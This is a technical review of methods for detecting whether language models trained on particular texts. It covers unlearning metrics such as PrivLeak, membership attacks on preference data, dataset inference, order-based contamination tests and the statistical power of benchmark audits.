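|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −99.8% | 1.00 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.53 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2% | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on retained text | 108.1% | 0.02 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, plus a penalty for changed predictions on retained text | −96.1% | 0.98 | 44.8 |
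| NPO | 24.4% | 0.42 | 0.0 |
| NPO, plus training on retained text | 105.8% | 0.03 | 40.5 |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a form of gradient ascent that pushes less hard as a text's probability falls below its original level, but it still overshot. The AUCs of 0.02 and 0.03 are measured inversions. Differences between the texts can't explain them, because Lee and colleagues assigned the articles at random and the retrained model's AUC was close to 0.5.

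A model can still know the content of a text when its score is inverted. After NPO with training on retained text, the model reproduced almost nothing of the forgotten articles word for word, but it scored 54.6 on questions about them, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the retrained model. An auditor relying on Min-K% would have called these articles unseen.

A PrivLeak score near zero doesn't prove that unlearning worked either. Plain gradient ascent came closest to zero on the news articles, but it destroyed the model, which scored zero on questions about the retained articles. A model that predicts everything badly may not predict forgotten text consistently better or worse than unseen text.

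Lee and colleagues also tested removing the Harry Potter books, which seven of the eight methods under-unlearned. Gradient ascent left a PrivLeak of −25.0% even though the model could no longer reproduce any of the text or answer questions about it. The same method can therefore under-unlearn one collection and over-unlearn another.

The sign of PrivLeak is easy to misread. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the same formula but treats positive values as under-unlearning, which is correct only if a high AUC means membership. In MUSE's own results, one method with a PrivLeak of 109.6% on the news articles is labeled "under-unlearn", which contradicts the benchmark's rule. The score of the model before unlearning shows which sign means under-unlearning, because that model must be under-unlearned.

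Changing the orientation also changes the size of PrivLeak. With a retrained AUC of 0.47, the measure can range from −100% to +113%. In the usual orientation, the 108.1% would become (0.02 − 0.53)/0.53, or about −96%. Publishing both AUCs with the percentage would avoid this problem.

Some evaluations treat a larger change in the detector's score as better unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) counts a higher AUC as better forgetting, where a high AUC means that the forgotten texts look unseen. Its method scored 0.637 and the strongest competitor scored 0.613. But the goal is to match a model retrained without those texts, so the higher score is better only if the retrained model's AUC is above 0.625. If that AUC were 0.5, the competitor would be closer to the goal.

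PrivLeak can also change for reasons unrelated to forgetting. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model's PrivLeak score indicated successful unlearning, but no longer did after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. Quantisation adds no information about the texts, so the unlearning had probably hidden their influence without erasing it.

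### Which AUC to aim for

An unlearned model should match the AUC of a model retrained without the forget set, because that AUC reflects any differences between the forgotten and held-out texts themselves. For example, if the forgotten texts are easier to predict, the retrained model might have an AUC of 0.60. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.50 would then have overshot the target, even though its score looks ideal.

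An AUC below one half is therefore not, by itself, evidence of over-unlearning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested Min-K% on emails from the Enron corporation and found an AUC of 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards. Someone who saw only the second figure might attribute it to unlearning, though the AUC was nearly as low before. *PrivUn* concludes that Min-K% can't detect whether unlearning has occurred. The low AUCs could also come from a difference between the two groups of text, or from calculating the AUC in MUSE's direction.

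SemEval-2025 Task 4, an unlearning competition, used a fixed target. Ramakrishna and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo models to memorise a set of documents and asked teams to remove some of them. They scored privacy as

1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|,

which penalises both directions but doesn't record which one occurred. The second-placed team's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.048, so its AUC was either 0.024 or 0.976. Ramakrishna and colleagues took the low score as a sign that the information was not fully removed. Over-unlearning is more likely, because the model did very well on the competition's tests of whether it could still reproduce the removed documents or answer questions about them.

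In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied NPO with two groups of settings. The two resulting models failed in opposite directions, with AUCs of 0.022 and 0.818 in the usual orientation. Merging their weights gave an AUC of 0.501. But the merged model answered questions about the removed documents with strings of sixes, and did the same when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its score on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35.

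When no retrained model exists, the best substitute is a copy of the model from before it trained on the texts. Xu and colleagues tried this with the original OLMo model and got 0.46, not the official target of 0.5. But the original model had probably seen the members already, because Ramakrishna and colleagues took the biographies for this test from OLMo's pretraining corpus.

A developer can avoid the problem by randomly splitting comparable texts in half before training and leaving one half out. A model retrained without the other half would then have an AUC of 0.5, apart from sampling noise. An auditor with neither a random split nor a retrained model can use an unrelated model that trained on neither group, but its AUC is only a rough guide to the target's. *Less is More* (2026) sensibly reports PrivLeak only when a retrained model is available. Without one, an auditor can report the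 raw AUC and its orientation but shouldn't use it to certify removal.

### Testing each text separately

Matching the retrained model's AUC is necessary for successful unlearning but not sufficient. Suppose unseen texts have an average loss of 2.5, and unlearning leaves half the members at 1.0 and the other half at 4.0. With the same standard deviation as before, the AUC is 0.50, but most members are easy to identify because their loss is far above or below 2.5.

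*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of failure with U-LiRA, a version of the likelihood-ratio attack that replaces the reference models trained on a text with models that trained on it and then unlearned it. The attack doesn't assume that seen text has a lower loss, since a loss far above that of models that never saw the text is as informative as one far below it.

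They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 of their own, made up of 100 random strings, 100 examples of private details and 100 false or adversarial answers. They then unlearned one group at a time. One of the two unlearning methods used no gradient ascent and only continued ordinary training on the retained examples. With this method, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private details and the false or adversarial answers. Its accuracy on the random strings was lowest after two passes, rose from the third, and by the tenth had returned to its level before unlearning.

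Hayes and colleagues attribute the rebound to over-unlearning, which makes a text identifiable by its extremely high loss. A model can therefore over-unlearn a text even when no one deliberately raises the loss on it.

They also tried stopping gradient ascent separately for each random string, dropping a string once its probability fell below the average for models that had never trained on it. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling, probably because unlearning the remaining strings trained the model to give any random string a large loss. U-LiRA was still more than 75% accurate at the end.

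Anyone who kept a copy of the model from before unlearning can also look for the removed texts by comparing the two versions. In tests that included GPT-Neo 1.3B, *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that this comparison identified members better than attacking the original model alone. Even full retraining without the removed texts may not prevent detection. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) classified texts as unseen, forgotten or retained, using a small Pythia model. On one dataset, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the forgotten texts was 71% after retraining and 56% after gradient ascent. A retrained model has never seen the forgotten texts, so the 71% must come from access to the earlier model or from differences between the groups of text.

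### How preference training lowers probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. For each answer, it takes the change in log-probability relative to a reference model, usually the model from before this training. It then minimises

−log σ(β × [change for the preferred answer − change for the rejected answer]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. Only the difference between the two changes matters. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability goes from −40 to −45, and the rejected answer's goes from −42 to −60. The difference is −5 − (−18) = 13, and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24. The training has succeeded by its own measure, although both answers have become less likely.

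In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. They first produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average during training. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03.

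Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to similarity between the two answers. If the model represents them in nearly the same way, a change that makes the rejected answer less likely also makes the preferred one less likely. They measure this similarity with the CHES score, which sums the model's internal vectors over each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 answer pairs from the same preference dataset. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

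These experiments measured probabilities and did not compare members with non-members, so an inversion for preferred answers is only an inference from the training objective, and an uncertain one. Comparable answers outside the training data may lose just as much probability, which would keep the AUC near one half. If some preferred answers become more probable and others less, no single orientation of the score will work for all of them.

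### Membership attacks on preference data

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) introduced PREMIA, an attack that divides an answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under a reference model. The attack assumes that preference training raises this ratio for preferred answers and lowers it for rejected ones, so it treats a high ratio as evidence of membership for a preferred answer and a low ratio as evidence for a rejected one. For a whole pair, PREMIA subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's.

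They compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. In PPO the preference pairs train a separate reward model, which then grades answers that the language model writes itself. These are the AUCs for Mistral-7B on questions and answers from Stack Exchange:

| Training | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

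The near-chance results for PPO suggest that the members and non-members are well matched, so the higher AUCs probably come from DPO itself. If Feng and colleagues scored rejected answers by their stated rule, treating a high ratio as a sign of membership would have given an AUC of 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. That would be a measured inversion, though only for a score that uses a reference model. Preferred answers, with an AUC of 0.80, showed no inversion in this test.

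The plain perplexity results are harder to interpret. On rejected Stack Exchange answers, perplexity's AUC after DPO was 0.54 to 0.59 across five models. If Feng and colleagues reversed the perplexity score for rejected answers, as they did the ratio, the usual orientation would give AUCs of 0.41 to 0.46, a mild inversion. If they didn't, DPO made the rejected members slightly easier to predict, which is hard to reconcile with the lower ratios on the same answers.

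Likelihood displacement would weaken PREMIA's score for pairs. In the DPO example above, the preferred answer's ratio is e^(−5), or about 0.007, and the rejected answer's is practically zero. The pair's score is the difference between them, about 0.007, which is barely above the score of 0 for a pair whose probabilities haven't changed. Subtracting the log-ratios instead would give 13, because DPO trains the model to increase that difference.

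PREMIA's performance also depends on the task. On film reviews, where the preferred answers were the positive ones, its AUC for pairs was 0.56 on Mistral-7B and 0.50 on a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. Feng and colleagues suggest that large models learn this easy preference without memorising the examples. In the first fifth of a pass through the data, Mistral-7B could already tell preferred reviews from rejected ones more than 90% of the time. On OLMo 2's preference data, the more effective general-purpose detectors also had an average AUC of 0.50.

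## Auditing a whole benchmark

A score that is almost useless for labelling single texts can still show that a model was trained on a whole collection of texts. Suppose training raises members' scores by 0.1 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.53. If the threshold is set so that 5% of non-members exceed it, only about 6% of members do. Averages vary much less than single scores. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of √(2/1,000), or 0.045 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.1 is 2.2 standard errors. With 4,000 texts in each group, the same gap is 4.5 standard errors.

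*Excess Separability* (2026) describes pooling as a different and much easier statistical problem than labelling single texts. It is easier only if the two collections match. If one collection scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher only because its texts are slightly more predictable, the gap is 4.5 standard errors with 4,000 texts on each side. Adding texts reduces noise but not bias, so a mismatch too small to matter for single labels can determine the result of a pooled test. A positive result for the collection also doesn't identify which items leaked.

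### LLM Dataset Inference

Tests that pool weak scores in this way are known as dataset inference. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, designed one for disputes in which an author accuses a developer of training on the author's work. The author supplies a suspect set of published texts and a reference set of comparable texts that the model can't have seen. A neutral arbiter then runs the test:

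1. Split each set at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in the A halves. They include loss, Min-K%, zlib and reference scores, and many of them overlap.
3. Fit a linear regression that uses these scores to predict 0 for suspect texts and 1 for reference texts.
4. Apply the fitted weights to the B halves, and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect texts get lower values on average.

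Maini and colleagues repeat this with ten random splits and combine the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). With this strict rule, ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just under their threshold of 0.1, and ten of 0.5 combine to 0.999.

They use a regression because no single score worked on every part of the Pile, and some that did well on one part had an AUC below 0.5 on another. The regression learns each score's direction as well as its weight, so an inverted score is as useful as any other. Learning the direction on half A and testing on half B also avoids the bias of choosing a direction after seeing the results.

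But the regression's labels are "suspect" and "reference", not "member" and "non-member", so it can easily learn a difference in date or subject instead. The test therefore assumes that both sets come from the same distribution and that the model never saw the reference set. Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts as the reference set, but these may not meet either assumption. Drafts are usually less polished than the final text, and they may share so much wording with it that they are near-duplicates of training data.

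With 1,000 texts on each side, the test gave a p-value below 0.1 for the training portion of all 20 parts of the Pile on Pythia-12B. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. The test gave no false positives when Maini and colleagues compared two halves of the held-out portion.

Many of the p-values were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. With 1,000 texts on each side, a p-value that low requires an AUC of about 0.64, whereas single scores on the Pile mostly have AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52. Combining 52 scores may detect membership much better than any single score does, or some of the training portions may differ slightly from the held-out ones. The test for false positives could not detect such a difference, because both of its halves came from the held-out portion.

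### Post-Hoc Dataset Inference

Suspect and reference sets are hard to match even when one author wrote both. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450. They ran LLM Dataset Inference on posts the model had not trained on, with other such posts as the reference. All five versions of the experiment produced false positives, with p-values of 0.002 or less, although a text classifier could barely tell the two sets apart (AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59).

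Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to a distribution shift between the groups. But they shuffled the posts before splitting them, so clustering is probably a more precise explanation. They took 5 to 25 snippets from each post, and the t-test wrongly treated these as independent. If snippets from one post are in both A and B, the regression can also learn to recognise the post. The classifier's AUC tended to rise with the number of snippets per post, which fits this explanation.

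Their own method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, generates its reference set:

1. Cut the suspect documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and divide them into two pools.
2. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on the first pool.
3. Cut each snippet in the second pool into a beginning and an ending, and have the generator write a new ending for each beginning. The real endings are the suspect set and the generated ones are the reference set.
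4. Train one classifier to tell real from generated endings using the text alone, and another using the text plus membership scores from the model under test.
5. On fresh pairs, test whether the second classifier separates real from generated endings better than the first.

Suppose the text-only classifier gives a generated ending a 55% chance of being generated and the real ending a 45% chance, a difference of 10 points. If the combined classifier gives 60% and 42%, the difference is 18 points, and the test attributes the extra 8 points to training. With this method, the two sets don't have to match as closely, but it assumes that the text-only classifier captures every difference unrelated to membership.

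A small classifier that learns from 1,000 examples of each kind may be unable to detect how predictable an ending is, which the model's loss measures. The membership scores could then improve the separation even if the model had never seen the real endings.

Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by forcing every regression weight to be positive, so that a score can contribute only if it points in the direction expected of members. Generated text is usually easier to predict than human writing, so without this constraint the regression could treat low loss as a sign of generated text and separate the two sets by a difference unrelated to training. The constraint doesn't help if the generated endings are harder to predict than the real ones. It could also cause the test to miss real training if later training has reversed the score.

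The quality of the generated text matters most. A classifier could identify GPT-4's paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.52 for text from the fine-tuned generator. With the GPT-4 paraphrases, the test classified every dataset as unseen, including those the model had trained on. Using a p-value threshold of 0.05, Zhao and colleagues correctly classified the trained and unseen portions of 16 parts of the Pile. Four of the unseen portions had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so a threshold of 0.1 would have produced four false positives.

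### What happens on real benchmarks

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC, which counts how often context hurts a model's predictions, and both forms of dataset inference. They used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters and sets of texts about as large as a typical benchmark. The detectors were correct in 201 of the 335 evaluations with known answers (60%).

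Adding up their results by method, and counting CoDeC's inconclusive scores as errors as they did, gives:

| Method | Evaluations | Correct | Correct if every verdict were "not trained on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 144 | 105 | 96 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 47 | 25 | 28 |
| CoDeC | 144 | 71 | 96 |
| Total | 335 | 201 | 220 |

Someone who ran no tests and assumed that the models had trained on none of the datasets would have been right more often than the three methods combined. The 60% depends on this mix of datasets, so it isn't a general success rate. LLM Dataset Inference did best, but it detected only 23 of the 48 datasets the models had trained on and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 96.

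Six of those 14 false positives came from OLMo 2. Its developers trained it on the training split of GSM8K but not those of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference flagged all three training splits on the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter models. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits of MMLU and DROP differ in difficulty, style or construction, which would violate the method's assumption of a matched reference set. Because the method also flagged benchmarks that the models had not trained on, its correct result on GSM8K is weak evidence that it detected training.

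The other false positives came from Polish language models. The method flagged a set of preference data with a p-value of 0.00 on models that had trained on it, but also on base models that had not yet done so. It did not detect the training split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in any of the medical models that had trained on it.

CoDeC gave similar scores to seen and unseen splits of the same dataset. On Pythia, European Parliament proceedings scored between 0.92 and 0.97 for the training portion and between 0.96 and 0.98 for the unseen portion. On OLMo 2, the unseen split sometimes scored higher. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K training split scored 0.56 and the unseen test split scored above 0.8. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the training split scored 0.17 and the test split scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Helpful templates might explain the low training scores,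 but they don't alone explain the difference between the splits, because the test problems have the same layout.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested open models from commercial developers, whose training data is not fully public. Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K, so they infer that its developers probably did not train on the GSM8K training set. CoDeC's low scores for Gemma 3 also suggest this. But both methods also failed to flag datasets that other models had trained on, so these results are weak evidence.

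### A reversed result and its repair

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference gave the wrong result in all eight tests on Hacker News, a collection of online discussions in the Pile. Zarzecki and colleagues ran it on Pythia models of four sizes, using 2,000 texts from the portion that the models had trained on and 2,000 from the unseen portion. At their threshold of 0.1, the method flagged the unseen portion as training data, with p-values from 0.006 to 0.049, but did not flag the portion that the models had trained on, with p-values from 0.32 to 0.45.

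They then repeated the test with the reference texts that Zhao and colleagues had released, whose generator had trained on nearly the whole collection. All eight verdicts were now correct. These are the results for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Texts for the generator | Portion | AUC, text only | AUC, text plus membership scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Trained on | 0.899 | 0.914 | 0.388 |
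| 2,000 | Unseen | 0.899 | 0.930 | 0.009 |
| Nearly all | Trained on | 0.525 | 0.591 | 0.002 |
| Nearly all | Unseen | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.876 |

With the weak generator, the text alone identified most of the generated endings. The membership scores added information about how artificial those endings were, and happened to add twice as much for the unseen portion. With the better generator, real and generated endings were hard to tell apart, so the improvement from the membership scores mostly reflected training.

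Reversing the verdicts would also have corrected the Hacker News results, but it would not have fixed the method. On three other parts of the Pile, the small-scale test cleared both the trained and the unseen portions, so reversing its verdicts would have flagged them all. The eight Hacker News verdicts are closer to one failure per portion than to eight separate failures, because all four models had the same training data and the test used the same generated texts for each.

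More data for the generator may not be the only reason for the improvement. Zarzecki and colleagues generated endings of 128 tokens in the small-scale test, whereas Zhao and colleagues had kept whole snippets to 64 tokens or fewer because longer generated text was easier to recognise. Across all four parts of the Pile, the number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to only 23 out of 32, and the test still failed to detect the trained portions of Common Crawl and Stack Exchange at every model size.

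An auditor often can't make this repair, because there is no text beyond the benchmark itself. Zarzecki and colleagues couldn't run the method on the GSM8K test set because it was too small.

### Testing the order of the items

One test avoids the reference set by comparing a benchmark with itself. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, start from the fact that people usually download a benchmark as a file with its items in a fixed order. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, and then it will find the published order more probable than a shuffled one:

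1. Join the items in their published order and measure the log-probability of the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the items and measure again, many times.
3. Count the shuffled orders that score at least as high as the published one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

If the published order scores higher than each of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. Its validity depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the items was equally likely to be the published one. Under this assumption, the published order would rank first among the 100 orders only one time in 100 for a model that never saw the benchmark. The predictability of the items doesn't affect this, because every order contains the same items.

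With 99 shuffles the p-value can't go below 0.01, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It divides the benchmark into consecutive blocks, for example 50. For each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. The published order only has to score above the shuffled average in most blocks, rather than above nearly every shuffle.

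To measure how many copies of a test set must be in the training data for the test to detect it, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets. They shuffled each test set first to guarantee exchangeability. For three sets that appeared once, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48. For sets that appeared ten times or more, they were below 10⁻¹⁰. In a second experiment, the test began to detect some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four.

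Many real benchmarks are not in random order. Items may be numbered in sequence, or questions about the same passage may be grouped, and a model can prefer such an order without having seen it. Oren and colleagues found this problem in MMLU, which consists of 57 files. For 14 of them, the test flagged GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. They dropped those files and combined the results for the other 43, which gave p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral 7B. They no longer call this proof, because dropping the flagged files can't guarantee that the rest are exchangeable.

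*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) reports a similar false alarm in models that take images as well as text. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the order test gave a p-value of 0.002 for one recent model and 0.0016 for BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that had almost certainly not seen the benchmark. PathVQA groups its questions by source slide, which probably explains both results. A second older model showed no preference for the published order, so checking only that model would not have revealed the false alarm.

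One of their other results held up better. Qwen2.5-VL preferred the published order of SLAKE, another medical benchmark, with a p-value of 0.0005, while neither older model did. They report that the preference disappeared when they put the questions in an arbitrary order. That check can't separate memorisation from grouping, since an arbitrary order removes the effects of both, and the PathVQA effect disappeared in the same way. The comparison with the older models is better evidence, although a stronger model might also be better at exploiting a grouped order.

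Even with a properly shuffled benchmark, the test can detect a leak only if the model saw items in their published order. It misses leaks where the developer shuffled the items before training, or where the model saw only scattered items, paraphrases or the source material of the questions. Oren and colleagues tested five open models on eight benchmarks, and only one model-benchmark pair had a clearly low p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. With 38 tests, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 4% of the time. They took the other results as evidence that the models had probably not seen most of these test sets more than 2 to 10 times, but the models could still have seen them once.

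### How small a leak an audit can find

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the benchmark is clean, or that the audit was unlikely to detect the leak. An audit's power is its probability of detecting a leak of a given size. Shihab and colleagues derived how power depends on the exposed fraction α (the share of items that the model trained on), the number of items m, and how strongly training changes the scores.

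The derivation for an average score is short. Let the efficacy e be the difference between the average scores of seen and clean items, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. If a fraction α of the benchmark is exposed, its average moves by α × e standard deviations. The standard error of an average over m items is 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift measured in standard errors is

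α × e × √m.

Halving the exposed fraction therefore quadruples the number of items needed.

A detector's efficacy cannot exceed the separability ρ, which is a property of the model's observable behaviour. If r is an outcome's probability for a seen item divided by its probability for a clean one, then ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over clean items. For example, an auditor might observe only whether the model completes an item word for word. If it does so for 20% of seen items and 10% of clean ones, r is 2 for a completion and 0.89 for a failure, so ρ² is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.012 = 0.11, and ρ is 0.33.

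Shihab and colleagues prove that no test based on these outcomes, however clever, can have a power greater than its false-positive rate plus

½ × √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

With 1,000 items, 5% of them exposed, and ρ = 0.33, this term is 0.28. An audit with a 5% false-positive rate would miss the leak at least two-thirds of the time. If α × ρ × √m is close to zero, the audit is barely better than flagging benchmarks at random.

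For an audit with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the shift must be about 2.486 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.645, which puts the threshold at 5% false positives, and 0.84, which puts 80% of contaminated benchmarks above it. The smallest detectable fraction is therefore

2.486 / (e × √m).

With 1,000 items, √m is 31.6, so an efficacy of 0.5 gives a result of 0.157, or about 16%. The AUCs in the table below assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

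| Efficacy | Equivalent AUC | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | None | None | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"None" means that the audit would fall short of 80% power even if the model had trained on every item. At an AUC of 0.51, typical of ordinary pretraining text, the audit would need about 5,000 items to reach that power, even if the model had trained on all of them. GSM8K would be much easier to audit, because zlib had an AUC of 0.89 there on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. With that AUC and the benchmark's 1,319 test problems, the smallest detectable fraction would be about 4%.

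These figures assume that the auditor knows the average score of clean items exactly. If the auditor estimates that average from n clean items, m in the formula becomes 1/(1/m + 1/n). With 1,000 benchmark items and 250 clean ones, that expression equals only 200, and the smallest detectable fraction at an efficacy of 0.5 rises from 16% to 35%. Auditing more of the benchmark would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the clean items.

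The formula also assumes that the clean items match the benchmark, since more items can't correct a mismatch.

### Planning an audit by simulation

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula and found it too optimistic. They paired six small models with two collections of text, Wikipedia and news. In each of the 12 cases, they split 1,400 texts at random and continued training the model on half. Nine cases passed their validity checks. They used the formula to calculate how many items an audit would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% leak, then ran the audit many times at that size.

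The audits fell short in all nine cases, with power between 1% and 74%. In the eight cases where the number of items needed could be estimated, the formula gave between 54% and 86% of that number, with a median of 59%. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, for example, the formula gave 31 items, which had a power of 69%, but about 52 were needed.

In an earlier round of tests, the formula was still wrong when Shihab and colleagues gave it the efficacy measured on the audit data itself, so the efficacy estimates were not the main problem. They suspect the bell-curve approximation, which is poor for averages of a few dozen scores, and their slightly conservative significance test, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

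The training signal was strong in these cases, so the formula required only 13 to 72 items. It may be more accurate for weaker signals and larger benchmarks, where the approximation should hold better. If the median error still applied to a benchmark of 1,000 items, the smallest detectable fraction in the main example would be about 20% instead of 16%.

Simulating the audit repaired the estimates:

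1. Score a set of known seen and known clean items, and set half of them aside.
2. From the other half, draw mock benchmarks with the chosen exposed fraction, and run on each the exact test that the audit will use.
3. Find the smallest benchmark size at which the test detects the leak at least 80% of the time, with a margin for uncertainty in the scores.
4. Check that size on the items set aside. If it falls short, try 1.5 times and then twice as many.

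In eight of the nine cases, this gave audits with a power of 79% to 92%. Six reached the 80% target, and the other two were too close to the target to tell whether they did. The audits were larger than necessary by a median of 36%. In the ninth case, the score that looked best on the calibration items did not work on the audit items. The simulated power never reached 80%, and the method recommended no size. The formula had recommended 22 items, and the resulting audit had a power of 1%.

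Finding a leak takes far fewer items than proving how large it is. Shihab and colleagues proposed a lower bound on the contaminated share, but it never rose above zero in audits of 512 items. Certifying a share of 10% to 20% with this bound would take roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group, more than most benchmarks contain.

Both the formula and the simulation require items the model is known to have seen and matching clean items. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has neither, so can't work out how large a leak the audit could have missed.

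## Checks to run before trusting a detector's labels

An auditor can test most of the assumptions behind a detector's label before using it. The checks below are listed in the order to run them, because failing an early check usually makes the later results uninformative, even if they look good.

### Test the texts without the model

The first check is to run a blind baseline on the texts under audit, because such baselines matched or beat published detectors on WikiMIA and similar sets. *Excess Separability* requires, before any audit, that someone who sees only an item's text do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from.

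It is better to require the upper end of the blind AUC's 95% interval to be below a fixed limit, such as 0.55, than to accept any blind AUC that is statistically compatible with 0.5. With 50 texts on each side, the interval extends about 0.11 either way, so even a blind AUC of 0.60 would pass the weaker test. Meeting the 0.55 limit takes about 260 texts on each side if the measured AUC is exactly 0.50.

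Passing this check doesn't rule out differences that the classifier can't detect, such as word order or how predictable a text is to a large language model.

If the texts differ, finding better-matched texts is safer than estimating the effect of the difference and subtracting it. *Excess Separability* tried subtraction with a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after allowing for uncertainty in the correction. The variation in the correction was 1.3 to 1.6 times the chance variation that the test had assumed for its result.

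### Measure the detector where the answers are known

Next, the auditor needs randomly assigned members and non-members. Meeus and colleagues recommend three sources: random splits released by the developers of some open models, random sequences inserted into training data, and fine-tuning on a random half of a collection. The checkpoint split of Pythia's training data is another source. With these sets, the auditor can measure the detector's AUC, orientation and error rates without differences in content skewing the results.

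If no random split exists, a benchmark's developers can commission a matching set of new problems. GSM1k, for example, was written to match GSM8K in human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of the answers. The match is only approximate, but a blind baseline can test it.

Error rates from a known-answer set may not carry over to another model or kind of text. For example, Fu and colleagues point out that low variation in a model's answers may indicate memorisation on programming tasks but is normal on multiple-choice questions. Known-answer tests are more useful for rejecting detectors than for approving them. A detector that fails on fine-tuned text, where the signal is strong, will probably fail on pretraining text too, but success on fine-tuned text is only weak evidence that it will work on pretraining text.

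### Score the same texts with a model that cannot have seen them

An older model, or one with a fully searchable training corpus, can serve as a negative control. If it produces the same gap between the two groups, the texts are the likely cause. This check catches differences in predictability that a blind baseline misses. It showed that the order test's result on PathVQA was a false alarm.

The control is weaker when the two models differ in ability, so it helps to use several comparison models, including at least one about as capable as the audited model.

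### Fix the orientation and the threshold on separate data

The auditor should use one set of texts to choose the score, the threshold, and whether high or low scores indicate that a text was in the training data, then apply those choices once to another set. Reversing the score's direction after seeing the results can make chance differences look like evidence that the detector works.

A threshold fixed in advance may not suit a new dataset. Zarzecki and colleagues took their thresholds from the papers that introduced each method. For CoDeC, a score above 0.8 counted as contaminated, below 0.6 as clean, and anything in between as inconclusive. Using published thresholds prevented them from tuning the cutoffs to their own results, but only 60% of the verdicts were right.

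A public record of the decision rule makes the check stronger. Shihab and colleagues call their rules "predeclared" rather than "pre-registered" because they fixed them in their own scripts, not in a public, timestamped registry. Readers therefore can't independently verify when the rules were fixed.

### Plant texts that the detector should find

The auditor can train a copy of the model on a few known items and check whether the detector finds them. If the detector misses them, a result of "no contamination" doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on the benchmark.

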